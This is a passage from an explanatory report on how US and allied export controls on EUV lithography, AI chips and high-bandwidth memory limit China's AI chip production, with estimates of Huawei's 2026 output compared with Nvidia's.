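# China's AI algorithms and its chipmaking limits under EUV export controls

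## What is diverging, and how did the export controls come about?

Chinese companies' artificial intelligence (AI) models trail the best American ones by months, but the Chinese factories that make processors to run such models trail the leading chipmakers by years and produce far fewer chips. One large reason is that China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has refused to let it ship them to China since 2019. The United States and its allies have since added controls on other chipmaking tools, finished AI chips and memory.

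Two figures from 2026 show the size of the contrast. In June, the Beijing company Z.ai released the AI model GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), based on evaluations run by the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts the model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which the American company OpenAI released the previous December. Going by release dates, that is a lag of about six months. In chip production, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce computing power equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia itself. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% even at the edges of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

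### Training, inference and the chips they need

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the search for good values for these parameters. The developer feeds the model examples from an enormous body of text, measures how far its output is from the right one, and adjusts the parameters slightly each time. Inference is the use of the finished model. When someone asks a chatbot a question, a computer runs the question through the parameters to produce an answer. A developer may train a model once, but inference continues as long as the model has users.

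Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying grids of numbers together. That is why graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others first designed for video games, displaced ordinary processors in AI, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). A grid multiplication splits into many small, independent calculations, and a GPU can do huge numbers of them at once. In 2017 Nvidia added units built only for this multiplication, each of which performed 64 multiply-and-add steps on every tick of the chip's clock. Even so, training GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 GPUs, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

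A fast processor also has to receive its data in time. When a model answers a question, the chip first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill that keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then produces the answer piece by piece, a stage called decode. Decode requires reading the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so it depends heavily on how quickly memory can deliver data. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the processor, to deliver data quickly. Memory has improved more slowly than computing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the computing speed of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, at the 16-bit precision common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. A country that wants to make its own AI chips therefore needs good memory as well as good processors.

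### Who makes what

No single company, and no single country, makes an advanced AI chip alone. The table sets the main Chinese firms beside their foreign counterparts.

| Stage | What the work is | China | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Laying out the chip's circuits | Huawei, with its Ascend chips | Nvidia (United States) |
| Processor manufacture | Printing the circuits onto silicon wafers | SMIC | TSMC (Taiwan) |
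| Memory | Making memory chips and stacking them into HBM | CXMT | SK Hynix (South Korea) |
| Lithography machines | Building the tools that print the circuits | No commercial EUV machine; early domestic DUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) |

The last row concerns immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, an older type that ASML sells alongside its EUV machines. They shine light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a thin layer of water. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can draw much finer patterns in fewer steps. Lee (2026) reports in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that Chinese firms have begun mass-producing their own immersion DUV machines. It is still unclear whether those machines work reliably and with few enough defects.

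Apart from Nvidia, every counterpart in the table is outside the United States. Washington can forbid an American firm to sell to China. To stop sales of Dutch machines or Korean memory chips, though, it has to persuade another government or claim authority over foreign goods because American technology went into them, and it has done both.

China's AI chip production has also relied on foreign components. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. It expects Huawei to use up its stockpiles of foreign components during 2026.

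### Manufacturing gap, compute gap and capability lag

Public debate tends to run together three quantities that can move separately.

The manufacturing gap is the difference between the AI computing power that Chinese and US chip suppliers produce in a year. Epoch AI compared Huawei with Nvidia and found a ratio of roughly 1 to 25. This is a slightly rough measure of the gap because both countries have other chip designers.

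The compute gap is the difference in computing power available to each side's developers, wherever the chips were made or are located. It is much smaller than the chipmaking gap because Chinese developers have bought so many foreign chips. CSIS projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. China's total would consist of 2.7 million Nvidia chips adapted to stay within American export limits and 1.9 million Huawei chips. Nvidia's share had been larger in 2024. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* compares about a million Nvidia GPUs legally delivered to China that year with some 200,000 Ascend 910B chips that Huawei reportedly made.

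The three-to-one figure has several weaknesses. It understates the gap by counting all chips as equal, although American developers have better ones. Leaving out smuggled chips and computers that Chinese firms rent abroad overstates it. The figure for Huawei also seems high. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025. Adding the 200,000 from 2024 gives about one million, little more than half of what CSIS projected for the two years. Using Epoch AI's estimate, China would have had about 3.7 million chips, and the ratio would be nearer four to one, still far below 25 to one.

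The capability lag is the number of months between an American model reaching some level of ability and the first Chinese model reaching it. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a low of four and a high of 14. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4, a leading Chinese model of spring 2026, about eight months behind. The lag may have shrunk since. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that, in a broad ranking of text models, K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until a month before K3's release.

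That headline shows how easily the measures can be confused. It is about the capability lag, and even if it were exactly right, we could not infer Huawei's output from it. Nor does Huawei's making 4% of Nvidia's computing power mean that Chinese AI is hopelessly behind, because imported chips, rented chips and better algorithms can each make up for some of the shortfall. CSIS also argues that China's ability to match a leading American model depends on whether one Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips in one place, which is possible even while the national total stays far behind.

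### How the controls built up

The first restriction on chipmaking tools drew little notice. EUV machines are on an international list of goods with both civilian and military uses, so ASML needs a Dutch licence to export one. The Dutch government granted a licence for a Chinese customer in 2018, but let it lapse in mid-2019 after lobbying from Washington. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. The restriction covered only EUV, so Chinese factories could still buy every DUV machine in ASML's catalogue.

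In May 2019, the US Department of Commerce put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars companies from sending American technology to listed organisations without a licence. Lee treats this as the start of the American campaign. At first, TSMC could still manufacture the chips that Huawei designed. In 2020 Commerce extended its rules to foreign factories that use American tools, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei then had to turn to SMIC. In December 2020 Commerce added SMIC to the Entity List too, with a near-total bar on equipment needed only for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and below. (These names label generations of manufacturing and no longer measure any particular part of the chip.) SMIC still had some chance of getting licences for older generations.

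The rules of 7 October 2022 extended American controls from particular companies to the whole of China. They denied China the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. They also barred American tools and engineers from helping any factory in China that made processors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer, with similar cut-offs for memory. Weaker AI chips and tools for older kinds of production stayed legal, and so, for the moment, did Dutch and Japanese machines with too little American content to fall under US law. The exemption for foreign machines was a serious gap, because SMIC had already used DUV equipment to reach 7-nanometre production in 2022, which CSIS describes as well beyond what experts had thought possible. SMIC did this by building up each fine pattern from several coarser exposures.

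Japan and the Netherlands partly closed the gap in the export controls in 2023. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July. The Dutch requirement took effect on 1 September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, the NXT:2000i and above. ASML could still ship some of these until the end of the year under licences it already held, and the less advanced 1970i and 1980i needed no Dutch licence. Chinese chipmakers bought heavily while these sales were still allowed.

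The American update of 17 October 2023 covered both chips and tools. The 2022 rules had defined a forbidden chip partly by the speed of its connections to other chips, so Nvidia had slowed the connections and sold the slower chips to China as the A800 and H800. CSIS counts 790,000 of them. The new rules dropped the connection test and restricted chips by processing power alone, both in total and relative to the chip's size. Nvidia responded with the H20, a much weaker chip that the new rules allowed. For tools, Washington now also claimed authority over the 1970i and 1980i if they were going to an advanced Chinese factory, on the ground that they contained American parts, however few. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those two models in September 2024.

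China could still buy at least some immersion DUV machines for about four years after it was refused EUV machines. SMIC now depends on those DUV machines to make advanced chips.

Memory was the last component to come under the controls. Chinese companies could buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from abroad until late 2024, and Huawei stockpiled it from Samsung. On 2 December 2024 the Department of Commerce restricted exports of HBM to China, including HBM made outside the United States. At the same time it added 24 types of manufacturing equipment to the controlled list and about 140 organisations to the Entity List. The ban applies only to HBM sold by itself, so memory already mounted on a permitted AI chip may go to China with the chip. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that Nvidia's H200 contains a type of HBM that China may not import separately.

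Since then, governments have tightened some controls and loosened others. In April 2025 the Netherlands extended its licensing to more of the equipment used to measure and inspect chips during production. In August the United States withdrew Samsung and SK Hynix's standing permission to bring American tools into their factories in China, and later replaced it with annual approvals. In January 2026 it loosened its controls on finished chips by moving exports of the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, as Tang and Tran (2026) describe in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences meant to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can use in data centres outside China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

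Much of the DUV trade with China is still lawful. ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its total sales in 2026, according to company results cited in Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). None of those sales can be EUV machines. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, putting up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The servicing ban may matter as much as the sales ban, since it would cover immersion DUV machines that Chinese factories already own and cannot easily keep running without the manufacturer's parts and engineers. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own rules into line. In late November 2026 the bill was still a proposal and the Dutch government was resisting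 it, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026).

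## Why does the lack of EUV machines limit China's chips?

Immersion DUV machines can produce wires about as fine as those on the newest American processors, but the factory has to build each of the finest layers in several passes. Every pass takes machine time and can introduce faults. This is manageable for a phone chip because it is small. A large AI chip has several times the area, so it is far more likely to contain a fault.

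### How light prints a circuit

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called resist. A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer from a plate called a mask onto a small rectangle of the film, and repeats this across the wafer. Chemicals wash away part of the film, and a plasma etches the pattern into the material underneath. The factory does this for each layer. It first makes the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and then the metal wires that connect them.

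Light spreads out as it passes through fine openings, so the image blurs once its details become too small compared with the wavelength. The Rayleigh criterion gives the limit:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, so the half-pitch is roughly the width of one line. Numerical aperture measures how much light the machine's optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, including the resist, the angle of the light and small corrections to the mask. Engineers try to lower k1, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

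ASML's best immersion machines put water between the lens and the wafer, which makes a numerical aperture of 1.35 possible. With a k1 of 0.28, the smallest half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nanometres (nm). A standard EUV machine has a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but its wavelength is 14 times shorter. Even with an easier k1 of 0.32, it reaches 0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 13 nm. Refining the DUV process would not help much, since a k1 of 0.25 still gives 36 nm.

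One immersion exposure can print lines at a pitch, or line-to-line spacing, as small as 80 nm, and one EUV exposure can print them at 26 nm. The finest wires on SMIC's most advanced chips have a pitch of 32.5 nm, which is far too small for a single immersion exposure but just within reach of a single EUV exposure. In practice, EUV has little margin at that pitch. Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning Advancements For EUV* describes a 28 nm pitch as still difficult to print in one exposure.

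### How a factory gets finer lines from coarse light

Multipatterning builds a fine layer in several passes, and its simplest version repeats the whole cycle of exposure and etching. If a layer needs lines 40 nm apart, the factory prints every second line, 80 nm apart, etches those lines, coats the wafer again and prints the remaining lines in the gaps.

The second set of lines is hard to place exactly in the middle of the gaps. Raaijmakers reports in the trade publication Bits&Chips that the alignment error of ASML's immersion machines fell from 3 nm in 2010 to 1.4 nm in the NXT:2000i. If the lines and gaps should all be 20 nm wide, a shift of 1.4 nm leaves one gap at 18.6 nm and its neighbour at 21.4 nm. A third or fourth exposure adds more alignment errors, and according to the trade site SemiWiki, chipmakers no longer favour the method for going below half the original pitch.

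Self-aligned double patterning avoids the second exposure. Raley, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking of EUV lithography line/space patterning versus immersion lithography multipatterning schemes*, went through the process as follows:

1. An immersion machine prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. Etching copies the lines into a layer below, where they form ridges called mandrels.
3. A deposition machine covers the ridges, tops and sides alike, with a thin and very even film.
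4. Etching strips the film from the flat surfaces and then removes the ridges themselves. The film on the sides stays behind, so each ridge leaves two thin walls, called spacers. The pitch is now 40 nm.
5. The spacers act as a stencil for etching the layer beneath.

The new lines form on the sides of the ridges, so nobody has to align them with the old ones. Self-aligned quadruple patterning runs the procedure twice, using the first set of spacers to make the ridges for the second. Raley and colleagues reduced the pitch from 120 nm to 30 nm this way. *Feature-Selective Etching in SAQP for Sub-20 nm Patterning* (Chen, 2020) describes going from 80 nm to 20 nm, which is finer than a standard EUV machine can print in one exposure. So the wavelength of DUV light does not by itself stop a factory from making very fine lines.

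Spacers produce long parallel lines, but a circuit needs wires that start and stop in particular places. The factory therefore adds more exposures to cut the lines, and it has to align those cuts with the lines already on the wafer. By Raley and colleagues' count, a fine wiring layer takes three immersion exposures, one for the lines and two for the cuts. A single EUV exposure prints the lines and their ends together, so they cannot be misaligned.

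The spacing can also go wrong. If the ridges are slightly too wide or the film slightly too thick, wide and narrow gaps alternate across the chip, a fault called pitch walking. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* reports a laboratory process that began at a pitch of 90 nm and had an average pitch walk of only half a nanometre. But narrower lines leave less room for error. Raley and colleagues found that the roughness of the gaps in their finished pattern was about 12% of the gaps' width. EUV produces lines with more ragged edges, which they considered the main thing it had to improve.

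### What the extra steps cost in time and masks

A chipmaking method has to draw very small features and do it quickly. Electron beams can draw extremely small features, and officials in Hangzhou announced a Chinese electron-beam machine that they said could draw lines 8 nm wide. But the beam draws point by point, which CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes as far too slow for making AI chips in volume.

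Multipatterning is much faster than that but still slower than EUV. ASML's NXT:2050i immersion machine exposes 295 wafers an hour. Van Gerven's *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* puts the NXE:3800E, a recent EUV machine, at a little over 220. Immersion, the older technology, is therefore faster per exposure, but if a layer needs three exposures, the immersion machine completes only 98 wafers an hour, and if it needs four, only 74. The EUV machine completes two to three times as many. This comparison leaves out the additional deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection that multipatterning requires, which need their own machines.

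TSMC's 5 nm process, N5, gives an idea of how many masks EUV saves across a whole chip. TSMC compared N5, which uses EUV for more than ten layers, with a hypothetical version that used only DUV. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* estimates from TSMC's graph that N5 needed about 81 masks and the DUV version would have needed 115. The 7 nm process before it, made entirely with DUV, used about 87. EUV therefore let TSMC make a much denser chip with slightly fewer masks than at 7 nm, while using only DUV would have required about a third more than at 7 nm.

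More steps also keep each wafer in the factory longer, so engineers wait longer to find out whether a change has worked. Chris Mack, a lithography specialist and one of Raley's co-authors, told Semiconductor Engineering that "nobody wants to do double patterning" because it is too expensive. Mack was talking about companies that could choose whether to use it, which SMIC cannot do.

### Why large chips suffer most

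Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random and one defect ruins a chip, then

Y = exp(−A × D)

where Y is the yield, A is the area of the chip and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. A chip survives only if no defect lands on it, and the odds of that fall exponentially as the chip gets bigger.

Epoch AI applied this formula to Huawei's chips. The Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC, has an area of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these chips work, the formula implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect density, an AI chip of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of exp(−8 × 0.26), or about 12%. Each wafer also has room for fewer large chips. Combining the two effects, Epoch AI calculates that a wafer would produce about 30 times as many working phone chips as working AI chips.

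The 70% is an assumption, since SMIC does not publish its yields. The formula also underestimates the yield of AI chips, because they contain many identical computing units. A designer can include a few spares, switch off the faulty units and still sell the chip. But the general pattern holds, and it explains why extra processing steps lower the yield of AI chips so much.

As an illustration, if every mask added the same number of defects and an 81-mask process had 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a 115-mask process would have 0.14. The yield of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would fall from 87% to 82%, which its maker could tolerate. The yield of an 800-square-millimetre chip would fall from 45% to 32%, so the factory would produce over a quarter fewer working chips.

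TSMC's N6 process is a version of its 7 nm process revised to use EUV for some layers. According to TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI*, customers who move an existing design to N6 without changing its size get a better yield because N6 is simpler and uses fewer masks than the original process.

### What SMIC has built without EUV

SMIC calls its advanced processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. N+1 is the 7 nm process it had reached by 2022. N+2 first appeared in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, a Huawei phone processor, and was reportedly a close copy of TSMC's 7 nm process (heise online, *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*). N+3 arrived in late 2025 with the Kirin 9030. TechInsights identified the process by taking the chip apart and measuring it (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025).

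The most detailed public account is *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. Ahmad, Wagner and their colleagues cut through a Kirin 9030 and examined the slices under an electron microscope. They did the same with the MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, which let them compare a process that doesn't use EUV with one that does.

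SMIC's N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors into each square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million in TSMC's process. Density depends mainly on the spacing between transistor gates and the height of the standard cell, the small block that designers repeat to build a circuit. Both processes place gates 57 nm apart, but SMIC's cells are 228 nm high and TSMC's are 240 nm. SMIC's earlier N+2 process had cells 252 nm high and gates about 63 nm apart, so N+3 fits roughly a fifth more transistors into the same space.

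This made SMIC's process more complex. The pattern of the transistors' fins, the thin upright strips of silicon through which current flows, is consistent with quadruple patterning of lines printed 128 nm apart, which divides their spacing by four. The lowest layer of wires, with a pitch of 32.5 nm, also appears to need quadruple patterning, and the next two layers need double patterning. On N6, double patterning is enough for the wires Ahmad and Wagner examined. SMIC also rearranged the cell to save space, for example by putting each gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC does not do on N6.

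The N+3 process used for the Kirin 9030 has 38% fewer transistors per square millimetre than the densest version of 18A, Intel's newest process. The Kirin's lowest wires have a tighter pitch than the 36 nm on Intel's current Panther Lake processors, which are made with 18A, but Ahmad and Wagner call this comparison cherry-picked. It covers only one layer of wires, and Intel can space those wires further apart because it has moved the power supply to the back of the chip.

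The difference is even larger for TSMC's newer processes. Epoch AI gives 224 million transistors per square millimetre for N3P, which TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin AI chips. That is almost exactly twice the density of N+3.

| Process | Maker | Uses EUV | Example | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N6 | TSMC | Yes | MediaTek Helio G99 | 108 |
| N+3 | SMIC | No | Huawei Kirin 9030 (2025) | 113 |
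| N5 | TSMC | Yes | Huawei Kirin 9000 (2020) | about 138 |
| N3P | TSMC | Yes | Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 224 |

As the N5 row shows, Huawei's flagship phone chip of 2020 used a denser process than its flagship of 2025, because TSMC has since stopped supplying the company. The N5 figure depends on the counting method, but N+3 is less dense by either estimate. Ahmad and Wagner give 138 million, while WikiChip Fuse estimated 171 million in early 2020, before TSMC had disclosed the exact dimensions.

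Sources disagree about what to call N+3. Ahmad and Wagner describe it as third-generation 7 nm. TechInsights called it a scaled-up version of 7 nm technology, clearly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, in *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025), TechInsights wrote that its performance was approaching the 5 nm class. Epoch AI uses both "7 nm" and "5–7 nm". These names no longer refer to any measurement, so the dispute has no exact answer, but N+3's density is much closer to that of TSMC's improved 7 nm process than to that of its 5 nm one.

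SMIC can probably still increase its transistor density. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a successor, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, matching TSMC's N5. SMIC would probably have to move another layer of wires from double to quadruple patterning, and they expect this step to take longer and cost more than the step to N+3. TSMC will also have advanced by then, and Epoch AI expects its chips to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

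### What lower density does to a chip

With fewer transistors in the same area, a designer has to leave something out, such as arithmetic units or the fast memory that supplies them with data. Older processes also use more energy for each operation because their larger transistors and wires take more electric charge to switch. TSMC said N5 transistors ran 15% faster than those of its 7 nm process at the same power, or used 30% less power at the same speed.

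The Kirin 9030 shows the effect on a finished product. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Pro version performs much like a leading Android phone from three years earlier, and it lags even further behind on energy use. The chip's fastest core draws 4.5 watts. One of Apple's low-power cores draws 1 watt and is 20% faster on integer arithmetic, so it does more than five times as much work for the same energy.

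SMIC's process accounts for only part of that gap, because Apple also designs better cores. An older Apple chip, the M1 from 2020, helps separate the two effects. TSMC made it on its 5 nm process (N5), and its fast core draws about as much power as Huawei's but is 57% faster. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, largely because of its design, and its clock runs about 16% faster, which is close to the 15% gain TSMC advertised for N5 over its 7 nm process. This split slightly understates the effect of SMIC's process, because a denser process also gives designers more transistors, which they can use to increase the work done per cycle.

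Similarly, density accounts directly for only a small part of the present gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's AI chips. Nvidia's B300 has a peak speed 6.75 times that of Huawei's Ascend 950 at 4-bit precision, a very coarse number format common in AI. The B300 has about twice the silicon area, and it is made on a version of TSMC's 5 nm process that is perhaps 20% denser than N+3. Together, area and density account for a factor of about 2.4. The remaining factor of nearly three must come from circuit design, clock speed and the amount of power each chip can use. Density will matter more as Nvidia moves to N3P. The difference in area is also partly due to SMIC's lack of EUV machines, because its yields make large dies so expensive.

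### How far larger or multiple dies can compensate

A chipmaker can compensate for low density with a bigger piece of silicon, or die, but only up to the size that lithography machines allow. An EUV machine from ASML exposes a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, and immersion machines have the same limit. An 800-square-millimetre die on N3P could hold up to about 180 billion transistors. The same number on N+3 would need nearly 1,600 square millimetres, which is far too much for one die.

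Yield would be a problem well before that. In March, TechInsights argued in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that N+3 can produce a good phone chip but is not a viable process for data-centre AI chips. It expected low yields because these chips are much larger and the process is new, with the limitations of DUV adding to the problem. It thought China might continue anyway out of national pride.

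Huawei already gets partly round this by joining smaller dies in one package. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the Ascend 910C. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies, since Huawei now depends much more on SMIC to make them.

The yield formula shows why this helps. Ignoring the waste at the edge, a wafer has room for about 88 dies of 800 square millimetres, and 11 of them would work at the defect density in Epoch AI's example. It has room for 176 dies of 400 square millimetres, and about 62 of those would work. The factory can test the smaller dies first and join only the good ones to make 31 two-die chips, almost three times as many chips from the same silicon.

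By May, TechInsights was more optimistic, writing in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) that smaller dies with advanced packaging would let Chinese companies reach reasonable yields and large volumes. The two articles are compatible if the earlier one is about large single dies. Epoch AI also reports that a version of the Ascend 950 with dies made on N+3 was in mass production by the first quarter of 2026, which supports the later article. It is still unclear whether the chips are profitable, because that depends on yields that neither Huawei nor SMIC has published.

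Joining dies also has drawbacks. Signals take longer to travel between dies than within one, and use more energy. Assembly can fail, and a failed package wastes every good die and memory stack inside it. Joining dies doesn't make the transistors more efficient, so a chip with twice as many of them needs roughly twice the power to run them all at the same speed.

Nvidia uses the same method with denser silicon. TSMC plans to offer packages with 5.5 times the area of the largest possible die in 2026 and 14 times in 2028. Huawei intends to go further by stacking layers of logic, beginning with a phone processor, as Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei's new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*. But as long as SMIC's density is half of TSMC's, a chip with the same number of transistors will take twice as much silicon, before counting failed dies, so SMIC will have to process more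 wafers to make the same number of chips.

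## How much AI computing power can China manufacture?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so their combined computing power will be 25 times that of Huawei's. SMIC's low transistor density and poor yields explain part of this gap, but the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a tighter limit on Huawei's production this year than the supply of processors.

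### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI calculated how many AI chips Huawei could equip with memory from each of its sources. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with identical processor dies. The 950PR uses slower memory that is easier to obtain, while the 950DT uses HBM. Huawei is also still making last year's Ascend 910C with its remaining foreign HBM.

| Chip | Memory and its likely source | Units | H100-equivalents |
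|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM, from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. At 8-bit precision, the Ascend 950 reaches 1,000 trillion operations a second and the H100 1,979 trillion, so each 950 counts as about half an H100. The 910C cannot work directly with 8-bit numbers, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16-bit precision. The total of 880,000 H100-equivalents implies that a 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100.

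Huawei's newest chip is slower on paper than the one it replaces. CFR noticed the same drop in Huawei's published plans and said it might mean the company was struggling to get advanced chips made in China. The 950's smaller dies fit that explanation because they are easier for SMIC to make.

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have the computing power of 23 million H100s, or nearly four H100s per chip, while Huawei's chips average 0.6. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about 15% of the computing power.

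Some of these inputs are more reliable than others. The number of 950PRs comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI estimated the number of 910Cs from what was left of the HBM that Chinese companies had bought before the American restrictions of December 2024. Those companies had about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks. If Huawei received 80% of them, it had 166 million gigabytes. Its production up to the end of 2025 would have used about 122 million, including memory lost in faulty packages. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for 280,000 910Cs, again allowing for faulty packages. Using memory smuggled in during 2025 left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

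Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors. But its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips this year, although its estimate of the mix of chips could still be wrong.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI computing output, which would bring the national total to roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, still under 5% of Nvidia's output. According to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, followed by Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX. Iluvatar is sending ByteDance 100,000 chips this year, twice as many as before. Huawei and its competitors need the same scarce memory, so Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's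 HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

### Why memory runs out before processors

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected memory to limit Huawei's output of Ascend chips in 2026 more than the supply of processor dies. They expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines that year, and their main scenario for Ascend chips needed no more than 20,000. They estimated that Huawei could make over five million 910Cs in 2026 without a memory shortage, but only 250,000 to 300,000 if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

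Chinese officials also seem to see HBM as the bottleneck. In trade talks, they asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, and Patel and colleagues point out that the officials did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. But they may have asked only for what they thought they could get.

Even with unlimited memory, Huawei would be far behind Nvidia. Five million 910Cs would be about four million H100-equivalents, or 17% of Nvidia's output in 2026. That figure is probably optimistic, because it depends on SMIC making very large dies in quantity at yields that nobody outside the company can check.

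HBM is hard to make for some of the same reasons as large processors. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* lists three components: the memory dies, a base die and the packaging that joins them. The manufacturer grinds the memory dies down to a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, etches vertical holes through them, fills the holes with metal to carry signals and bonds the dies into a stack. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer had a 96% chance of being sound, 72% of eight-layer stacks would work, but at 85%, only 27% would.

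Actual yields are in that range. Only 20% to 30% of the HBM3E chips made by CXMT, China's main memory maker, are usable, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). HBM3E is the generation that brings in most of the world's HBM revenue. SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, has a yield of about 70%. In tests, CXMT's version performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. In late October, CXMT still planned to start limited production within two months because Chinese chip designers were so short of memory.

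Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM looks high. Each chip needs four HBM stacks, so Huawei would need almost a million working stacks in 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. Huawei has not named the supplier of the HBM it sells with its chips. The first computing cluster built from 950DTs started work only in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). It cost a billion yuan, which would buy at most 4,000 of the chips at the price Huawei was quoting in September.

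This hardly affects the comparison with Nvidia, however. If Huawei made none of those 240,000 chips in 2026, its output would fall from 880,000 to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or from 3.8% of Nvidia's to 3.3%.

Prices have risen sharply because of the shortage. In September Reuters reported that Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. On the black market, a unit of HBM3E that cost several hundred dollars a year ago now costs about $4,000, according to a Shenzhen broker whom Stan quotes in *HBM smuggling* (2026). If a unit is one stack, the memory for a 950DT would cost about $16,000.

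### How Huawei managed until now

Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC through an intermediary, in violation of export controls. Each 910C uses two dies, so these were enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up the dies by about the middle of 2026, but they thought SMIC would be able to make enough replacements by then.

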